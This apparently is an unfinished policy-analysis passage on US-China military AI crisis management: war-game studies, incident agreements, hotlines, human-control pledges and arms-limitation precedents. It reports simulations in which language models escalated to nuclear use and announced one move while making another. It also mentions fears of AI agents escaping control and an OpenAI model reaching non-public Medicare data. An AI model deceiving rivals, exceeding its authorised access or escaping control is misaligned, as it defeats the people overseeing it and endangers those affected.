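Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, ran an exploratory war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future Pacific crisis in which American and Japanese forces faced Chinese ones, and players could choose how much freedom to give their machines. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also switched systems to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. This second result is more worrying because it suggests that leaders might give up control as a threat, even when the pace of events doesn't force them to.

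*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared how teams drawn from 214 national security experts handled a fictional US-China crisis with how models from OpenAI's GPT series simulated the same teams. The experts and the models agreed on the broad course of action but differed on many specific steps, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling the models that the team consisted of pacifists, or of aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their choices.

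*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, this one without human players. Eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated at least some of the time, often in sudden jumps, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to make it helpful and safe. A military would be unlikely to install that version, and all five models are now obsolete.

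Later studies used better models but did not settle the matter. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others, and the models tended to suggest milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models could announce one move and make another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a stated deadline.

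The finding about deadlines is relevant to the collision near the reef, where the difficulty is the tight timetable. The 95% figure deserves much less weight. Payne's models had a menu with many nuclear options, had no population to lose, and may have treated the exercise as a game. Rivera and colleagues likewise chose the list of actions and how many "escalation" points each was worth. Changing those choices could change the results.

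Human players don't face real consequences either. An expert who orders a strike in a game has no voters, generals or party committee to answer to. A single game like RAND's can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it would happen. Real governments also hold back for reasons game designers don't know, because the relevant orders are secret. The games do give planners possibilities to check, such as whether officers would increase their boats' autonomy to look tough.

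### Rules for ships, drones and contested waters

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. The two governments began talks in 1967 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It regulates dangerous manoeuvres, bars crews from simulating attacks on each other's ships and gives them signals for announcing their intentions. It also set up regular meetings for the two navies to review incidents. The agreement put no limit on either fleet. Horowitz and Scharre refer to its "perceived success". Their caution is fair because relations between the two countries were also improving in the early 1970s.

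The United States and China have two comparable arrangements. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998 set up regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, and a 2014 memorandum added rules of behaviour for encounters. Incidents have continued, probably in part because China objects to American patrols and surveillance flights near its coast, whereas the American and Soviet navies both operated worldwide and wanted the freedom to do so. Some of the dangerous manoeuvres may therefore be deliberate attempts to drive the Americans away, and rules meant to prevent accidents can do little to stop those.

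Both arrangements are working at the moment. The two militaries met under the MMCA in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how well each side had followed the 2014 rules over the year. The official account, China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), contains nothing on AI or uncrewed vessels. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the two sides also agreed on topics for the 2027 working group, but neither has published them. Uncrewed vessels would be an obvious topic, because the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its having a commander and a crew, and lawyers disagree about the legal status of a boat with neither.

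Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave around other countries' forces, have governments share information about deployments in disputed areas, and give their militaries a way to ask questions, possibly including a hotline for incidents in progress. It need not be legally binding, but they thought it should be written down so that everyone knew what to expect.

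A major practical advantage of the proposal is that anyone with radar can monitor how a drone moves, without needing access to its code, which inspectors can't see from outside. Under a hypothetical rule that uncrewed boats must stay 500 metres from crewed ships, a breach would be visible whether an order, a bug or a hacker caused it, so the victim could complain without proving intent. A state whose boats kept breaking the rule by accident would have to fix them or accept that others will assume the breaches are deliberate.

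Rules like this last longest when breaking them hurts the violator. Horowitz and Scharre's example is the rule that armies must accept surrender, because an army that breaks it faces enemies who fight to the death. By contrast, the old rules of naval war required a raider to stop a merchant ship and see to its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk, so in the First World War the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. An autonomous incidents agreement would probably hold up better in peacetime patrols than in a war, when a drone that keeps its distance may be giving up its main advantage.

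The idea has drawn some interest in China. Horowitz and Scharre cite a February 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, recommended confidence-building measures on military AI modeled on the 1972 agreement. One officer's article is weak evidence of official policy, but a serving colonel would be unlikely to publish something his superiors found outrageous.

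*Marking* would have each side use paint, lights, flags or a radio signal to show how autonomous its systems are. Pilots already send a similar signal when they tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath. The rival can see the missiles, but it can't verify a light that means "a person is steering this boat". A navy might switch the light on to discourage an attack, or switch it off to suggest that its boat will retaliate automatically. Many boats also change modes during a mission. Operators have sometimes misunderstood the automation on their own equipment, and a rival crew watching a flashing light from two miles away would be more likely to misunderstand it.

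Governments could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as airliner routes, demilitarised zones and waters that two countries claim. These *no-go areas* are the simplest measure to check. But in the waters where an incident is most likely, withdrawing looks like giving up a claim. Horowitz and Scharre expect the idea to work best where both sides already admit a dispute exists and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart. That excludes much of the South China Sea, where Beijing describes its sovereignty over the islands as indisputable.

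Rules that fail to prevent a clash can still limit how bad it gets. In agreements of 1996 and 2005, India and China restricted the use of firearms along their disputed Himalayan border. The agreements did not prevent the fighting of 2020, but both sides generally kept to fists, stones and clubs, which probably saved lives.

### Hotlines and the record of unanswered calls

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the scene and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

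A 1971 agreement added a duty for each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. The two sides could agree on this partly because everyone knows what a nuclear detonation is.

American officials have found it much harder to reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing in China, where the authorities held them for 11 days. American diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take their calls, even though the two countries had signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) three years earlier. Twenty years later Kurt Campbell, the White House's Asia policy coordinator, complained that the few times Americans had used the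 hotlines to China, they had "rung in an empty room".

Beijing has also closed channels on purpose. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). The two militaries agreed to resume contact only when Presidents Xi and Biden met in November 2023, and the MMCA meetings restarted in April 2024.

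The balloon crisis fell within that gap. In early February 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing called it a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course, and Washington called it a spy balloon. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who refused. The Chinese defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. American officials later told reporters that the wind may have pushed the balloon off its planned route, which would make Beijing's account partly true. The incident is about as close as real events have come to the reef scenario, because an uncrewed craft was in the wrong place and neither side could prove why.

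A month later a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. Austin spoke to the Russian defence minister the next day, even though the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. Bad relations alone therefore can't explain why China doesn't answer American calls.

Beijing breaks off military talks partly to show displeasure. In November 2024 the Chinese defence minister again declined to meet Austin, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that this was the first time the talks had broken down in a year. Chinese officials and scholars have also argued for years that if the United States can count on a phone call to clear up any incident, it will send more planes and ships close to the Chinese coast. The argument has some merit, but American patrols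 continued through the 2022-23 suspension, so closing the channels evidently did not stop them.

### The incident channel of September 2026

At talks with China in New York on 20 September, the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Six days later both governments announced that they would set up the mechanism. The Chinese statement was a page long and, ABC News noted, gave few details.

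In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He still described the channel as a plan in a speech on 10 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). The September announcement therefore seems best understood as an agreement to create a channel, with its contents to be decided later.

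The two governments may not have the same channel in mind. China's statement referred to "AI-related incidents", a phrase broad enough to include our two patrol boats. Bessent described a direct way for each government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its "SI" models. The risks he discussed with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, were AI agents that escape control and criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. As an example of what had caught Beijing's attention, he mentioned a case in which the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. These concerns all involve advanced models that act in unintended ways or are misused, so a drone running ten-year-old navigation software might not count, even if it sank a ship.

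As of 17 November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

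The reporting threshold may be the hardest of these to settle. If it is too low, American officials will get a message every time a Chinese chatbot leaks a document, and will soon stop reading them. The first message may arrive after the damage if the threshold is too high. Governments are also reluctant to report failures of their own models, since this reveals a weakness and invites blame. The duty to report would be easiest to keep when the other side will notice the incident anyway and silence would look hostile, such as when an AI agent has broken into a foreign power grid.

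Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If an allied government had to wait three months, a hotline between Washington and Beijing won't carry prompt warnings unless companies must report incidents quickly to their own governments.

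In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Godek and Elmgren argue that an emergency channel would work better if regular meetings supported it. They propose a standing dialogue in which officials would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, write notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists, and the dialogue would start in phases. For military AI "in the physical world", they would adapt existing channels: the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), the defence policy talks and the telephone link between the defence ministries.

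This division of labour makes sense because naval officers have experience with collisions at sea that the Treasury, which has led on AI for the American side, lacks. Cases that fall between the two would be harder to assign, such as an AI agent of unknown origin disabling a naval base's fuel supply. Each government would need to decide in advance who handles such cases, or officials could spend the first two hours working out whose job it is.

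Godek and Elmgren take the MMCA as their model because it has survived so long, and conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But the MMCA met those conditions reasonably well in 2022, and China cancelled it anyway. An AI dialogue might be a little less vulnerable to cancellation, since a runaway model threatens China as much as anyone and has nothing to do with American patrols. But Beijing could still easily suspend the dialogue the next time it wanted to protest about Taiwan.

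### The military memorandum

The two militaries are also negotiating their own memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that officials had been discussing better channels before Xi's visit to Washington. The visit ended with an agreement to sign the memorandum "as soon as possible", in Xinhua's words. Neither side has published a draft, and nothing public indicates whether it will mention AI.

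The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, the natural place to work on this, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the army's international cooperation office led the Chinese. They discussed additional channels and faster communication, and agreed that practical measures were important, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), the Chinese defence ministry spoke of carrying out the presidents' consensus and avoiding miscalculation. Neither account includes a signing or a date for one.

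By mid-November the negotiators were trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit, but disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing them down, according to unnamed sources cited by the *South China Morning Post*. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) relayed the newspaper's report in the Russian magazine *Profile*. If the report is right, the delay for once came from Washington rather than Beijing.

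The summit on 19 November produced the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions, Reuters reported. The memorandum appears not to have been signed by early December. According to Global Times, Xi called for "establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" at a three-way meeting with the American and Russian leaders on the same day. His call suggests that he thought this work was unfinished. A possible visit by Hegseth, which Chinese reporters had asked about the week before the summit, would be an obvious occasion to sign.

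The two militaries already have a written procedure for crisis calls, so a signature on a new one would matter less than it sounds. The existing procedure, agreed in 2015 as an annex to an earlier memorandum, covers the use of their defence telephone link. It was in force when Wei refused to speak to Austin in 2023. A new text could improve on it by naming duty officers on each side who may answer at once without permission from the top, and by committing both governments to keep the line open during political disputes. For the reef collision, a Chinese colonel who could say within an hour "that was not an order, and we are holding our other boats back" would be more useful than a call between ministers the following week.

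## Commitments to keep humans in control of force

Governments have pledged to maintain *human control*, a requirement that people make, or can stop, specified military decisions. The pledges are meant to keep people giving the orders, without which an officer could not truthfully say "that was not an order." Nearly every government supports the principle, but they disagree about which decisions it covers and how much the person has to do.

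### What a pledge could require at each stage

An attack has several stages, and a person may take part in only one. Researchers at the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's National Defense University, want anyone who describes an AI system as autonomous to specify which of its functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice. A pledge of human control needs the same detail, because it could require very little human involvement at each stage or a great deal.

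| Stage | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | A commander approves the aim of the operation | The commander also sets the area, the time limit and the kinds of target, and knows how the software behaves within them |
| **Target selection** | Somebody can see the list of targets that the software proposes | An analyst checks the evidence for each target against other sources |
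| **Authorisation** | Somebody approves the attack, perhaps as a single batch | A named officer approves each strike, with time to examine it and real freedom to refuse |
| **Supervision** | An operator watches a summary of many weapons at once | An operator follows few enough weapons to notice a mistake in time |
| **Abort** | The weapon shuts itself down after a set period | An operator can call it off until moments before impact |

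Human control at one stage can partly make up for a lack of it at another. A commander who sends a weapon to attack warships in an empty stretch of sea for one hour has already made most of the important choices, so that weapon needs less supervision than one that searches for gunmen in a city.

Supervising a weapon and aborting its attack usually depend on a working radio link. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, since jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. Armed forces therefore want autonomy most where operators are least able to intervene. A strict rule would require a weapon to abandon its attack whenever it lost contact, and an enemy would soon learn to defeat it with a jammer. This military disadvantage helps explain why governments prefer vague pledges.

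### One officer and 400 targets

If software proposes 400 targets in a day and one officer has to approve each before anybody fires, she has 72 seconds for each over an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, checking the whole list would take 133 hours, so it would need about 17 officers working full shifts.

If one in ten targets on a list of 400 is wrong, the list contains 40 mistakes. An officer working alone might miss 32 of them, while a full team might miss 8. These numbers are invented, but both arrangements would satisfy a pledge that only required a person to approve every strike. If the pledge also required enough time and information to judge each target, only the full team would satisfy it.

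An American targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that the Maven software let him sign off as many as 80 targets an hour, up from 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. That year the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that intelligence officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, often checking only that the target was a man. Its anonymous sources said the officers knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts examined every target independently. If the sources were right, a person still approved the targets throughout, so a pledge requiring only human approval would have changed nothing.

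An army could check whether its officers' approvals are a meaningful safeguard by looking at how often they reject targets. If an officer rejected four of 400 targets, and a later review found that 40 of the 400 were bad, she caught at most a tenth of the errors.

### The Lima statement

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese account used much the same language. The nuclear commitment was a line in each government's summary of the meeting, not a signed agreement, but CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says it took "a year of grinding diplomacy" to get.

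Both countries probably gave up little by making the promise, since neither is known to have wanted AI to launch nuclear weapons. It would rule out a fully automatic version of the Soviet "dead hand", but it does not specify which human must decide or what that person must know. CNAS wants officials to move the subject to working-level talks, where experts could settle the concrete details of implementation.

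Warning systems are the most important omission. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons. He helped inform the people who did, and software could take over his job without breaching the Lima statement.

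The leader at the end of the chain might then put too much trust in an alarm. If a warning system raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, it sounds reliable, but if a real attack comes on only one day in a million, about 99% of the system's alarms will be false, even if it never misses an attack. Petrov had some sense of this, but a president with ten minutes to decide might not, especially if the screen reports an attack with "high confidence".

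The text also does not cover advice to leaders. Software could predict how a rival would respond, rank the options and omit one, and the leader would still make the decision. In Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises, one AI model became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is some reason to care who or what draws up the list of options.

American policy had already gone further than the Lima statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. "Informing" would cover at least some warning and advice. The Lima statement omits the word, and neither America nor China has explained why.

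The statement also leaves out conventional weapons, even when they are aimed at nuclear forces. An AI system could find a Chinese mobile nuclear launcher and direct a conventional missile at it without anyone deciding to use a nuclear weapon. Chinese leaders might see little difference between that and a nuclear strike on the launcher.

### The Shenzhen understanding

The understanding that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit extends to conventional forces, but how far is unclear. He described it three times in one interview, each time more narrowly than the last.

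According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would require a human to be involved when a ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile, and even when software decides which truck to repair first. He then added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would allow autonomy in minor ones. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This last version covers only the start of an operation, so a president who orders an air campaign would satisfy it even if software then chose every target.

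The word "major" creates a further gap. An exchange of fire between two uncrewed patrol boats near a reef is not a major operation, but it could lead to one. On the narrower readings, the understanding would not cover the incidents most likely to lead to an unintended war. As with the incident channel, the term "SI" may also not cover simpler drone software.

It may be unfair to read a television interview as though it were a treaty, but neither government has published anything more exact.

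The Chinese account gives Bessent's version little support. Xinhua's report omits military decisions and presents human control of AI only as something Xi said the two countries "should" ensure. It does record an agreement on an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, so its writers distinguished between what the leaders agreed and what Xi called for.

Trump was even vaguer, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI.

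Neither government appears to have published anything since then that settles the matter. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) reported in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the agreement would work. By early December, the two governments seem not to have released a joint text, and China seems not to have confirmed the military part. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would give China a chance to confirm it.

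For now, the Lima statement is the firmer of the two commitments because both governments endorsed nearly the same wording. The Shenzhen understanding might cover far more, but China could deny that it promised anything about military operations, and its published account would support that denial.

### American and Chinese rules on autonomous weapons

National rules are more detailed than either summit commitment. The Pentagon issued the American rules, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised them in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS notes that the directive defines autonomy by the operator's role in targeting, regardless of the hardware. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...".

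The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before its first use in the field. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden barrage, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case. According to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the Pentagon also requires testing, and people must be able to step in if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

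Measured against the table above, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is fairly strong on planning and testing but weak on authorisation. The Pentagon decides what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgment, which depends on the weapon and the situation. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

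The rules may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced Biden's. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes the change as a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. No new version appears to be public.

The definition of an autonomous weapon needs the most attention, because no two bodies seem to agree on it, as Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. CSIS wants the Pentagon to count the software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that hits them. In the case of the 400 targets, an official who looked only at the drones might find that each flew to coordinates it had received and conclude that no autonomous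 weapon was present. CSIS wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy immediately because Russia is ahead, so it is not arguing for restraint. Its paper also shows how hard the term is to define. CSIS writes at one point that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", and a few pages later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

China has published no equivalent of the directive, but in papers for the UN talks in Geneva in 2018 and 2022, it defined the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. Such a weapon has five characteristics: it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed what people expect. Most analysts take this to mean that a weapon must have all five. It is hard to think of an army that would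 want one, so a ban on this class would prevent very little.

The 2022 paper adds a class of acceptable weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the laws of war and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A sea drone that hunts landing ships in a fixed area for six hours with its radio off wouldn't qualify as acceptable, because nobody could stop it. It wouldn't fall into the unacceptable class either, since it attacks only one kind of ship and doesn't learn. Chinese diplomats could therefore cite the paper both to defend such a drone of their own and to condemn an American one. Under the American directive, senior officials could approve such a drone.

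### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States has tried to turn its own approach into an international norm. The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. The declaration is not legally binding, but governments that endorse it commit to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train operators, test systems throughout their lives, and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. In May 2026, CNAS counted 54 other countries supporting it, but China and Russia are not among them.

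The February draft also asked states to maintain human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped that passage from the final version, which made the text easier to endorse but removed what might have been its most important commitment.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which any participating government can help shape. Support has fallen, especially from the two countries that matter most here.

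| REAIM summit | Outcome | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration of 20 principles | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The Call to Action was very general, while the Seoul text was more specific and included human control and involvement in decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse the Seoul text, but affirmed a similar principle in Lima two months later. Beijing evidently accepted the idea in some form, and may have preferred to agree on it directly with Washington.

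At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their rivals went ahead. That explanation may be too generous to the governments that did not sign, since Ukraine endorsed the principles even though it is at war and depends on drones. The United States and China, which have the most to lose from each other's advances, did not endorse them.

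### United Nations votes and the Geneva talks

Most states want firmer commitments. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. By 2025 the United States had switched to voting against. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for the latest resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). These resolutions are not binding, and large majorities are easy to assemble among countries that have no such weapons.

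Governments negotiate the actual rules in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia, and decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. The convention's review conference met there in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding protocol. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots puts the number of governments on that side at 98. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the 98 include some that were only open to negotiating one.

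The text became weaker over successive versions. The seven countries had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, still ending in a "draft protocol", Løvold reported. The conference's final decision on 21 November gave a group of experts two years to draw up an "instrument" and left open whether it would be binding.

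JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Under the previous mandate, from 2023, the same group was asked only for "elements of an instrument", so there has been some progress, though it is modest after more than ten years of talks.

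The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has published the elements it wants in a binding text. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot predict, and for limits on the targets, area and duration of use of all others. These limits would make human control at the planning stage much more concrete than anything the United States and China have agreed with each other. But either country could block the draft in 2028 or decline to join the protocol, which would bind only the states that accept it.

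### Whether pledges matter without limits

Critics can point out that none of these commitments removes any drones. On 30 November, eleven days after the Shenzhen summit, the Pentagon officials in charge of the new Autonomous Warfare Command issued the deadlines Vincent reported for setting it up. They had no reason to stop, because a promise to involve humans in major operations doesn't limit the size of the force. CNAS sees the lack of limits as an advantage, since talks could prevent accidents "without putting unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation".

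A rival may also disbelieve a state's pledge about how it will use weapons. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but American planners have never relied on that promise, and China has greatly expanded its arsenal since then. Rivals may likewise doubt pledges of human control, because a government at war can drop a pledge faster than it can build a new fleet.

Defenders of such pledges think that norms come first and limits may follow. Their best precedent is probably the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but not their manufacture. The great powers went on to build large stocks but did not gas each other's armies in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation may have restrained them more than the protocol did, since Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not respond in kind. Governments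 did not agree to ban the weapons altogether until 1993, 68 years after the protocol.

There is better evidence that written rules affect the armed forces that adopt them. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive, recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the department wrongly believed the original version prohibited autonomous weapons. He complained that such myths had created real barriers to developing these weapons. If officials hold back because they misread a permissive rule, a clear restriction might hold them back further. But each country's rule restrains only its own forces, and nobody has shown a similar effect in China.

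CNAS uses existing American policy to answer the objection that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China. The United States already has principles for military AI, so it could offer them as a shared standard without giving up much. The argument is partly persuasive, but it also implies that an agreement would change little about how American forces operate.

Only a strong pledge would have much effect on the build-up. CSIS reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission uses three to six people for each small drone that hits a target, and regards software as the only way to reduce that number. A rule that an officer must spend 20 minutes on every target would restore much of that labour. On the earlier figures, an army that wanted to strike 4,000 targets a day would need about 167 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and extra drones would be of little use without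 extra officers. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered such a rule, and neither could easily check from outside whether the other's officers were spending the full 20 minutes.

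## Limits on weapons, computing power and advanced AI development

Limits would affect how many weapons armed forces have, unlike pledges of human control, which affect how they use them. The best-known limit from before the nuclear age is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five countries agreed to stop racing each other to build battleships. It restrained them for over a decade, mainly because battleships were easy to count. Its main weakness was that the navies could still compete by building other kinds of ship.

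### Battleships and cruisers

The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Once navies had replaced their older ships, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the United States and Britain could each have 15 ships of the maximum size, and Japan nine. The five governments also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for limits on AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and note that it listed the ships for scrapping by name.

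A battleship took about three years to build in one of the few shipyards that were big enough, and anyone with a view of the harbour could see it. The treaty had no inspectors, so governments relied on each other's declarations, their own naval attachés and the press. Italy and Japan built cruisers that were heavier than they admitted, but no country hid a battleship while the treaty was in force.

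Cruisers could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry eight-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked. All five navies were soon building them at or near the maximum size. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed to cap them because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In 1930 the two countries and Japan agreed to limits of 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

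The treaty also allowed navies to turn some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which encouraged Japan to build the type of ship that would later replace the battleship. Japan converted two hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap, and both carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The treaty still had value despite this gap, because a race in 10,000-ton cruisers was much cheaper than one in 35,000-ton battleships. The limits ended because Japan would no longer accept a ratio that kept it weaker than its rivals. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later.

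### What a limit on AI could count

An AI equivalent of the battleship would have to be large, slow to build, hard to disguise and important enough to be worth capping. The last column of the table shows where competition might move, as it moved to cruisers in the 1920s.

| Limit | What it counts | Who is bound | What breaks it | How a state could keep competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
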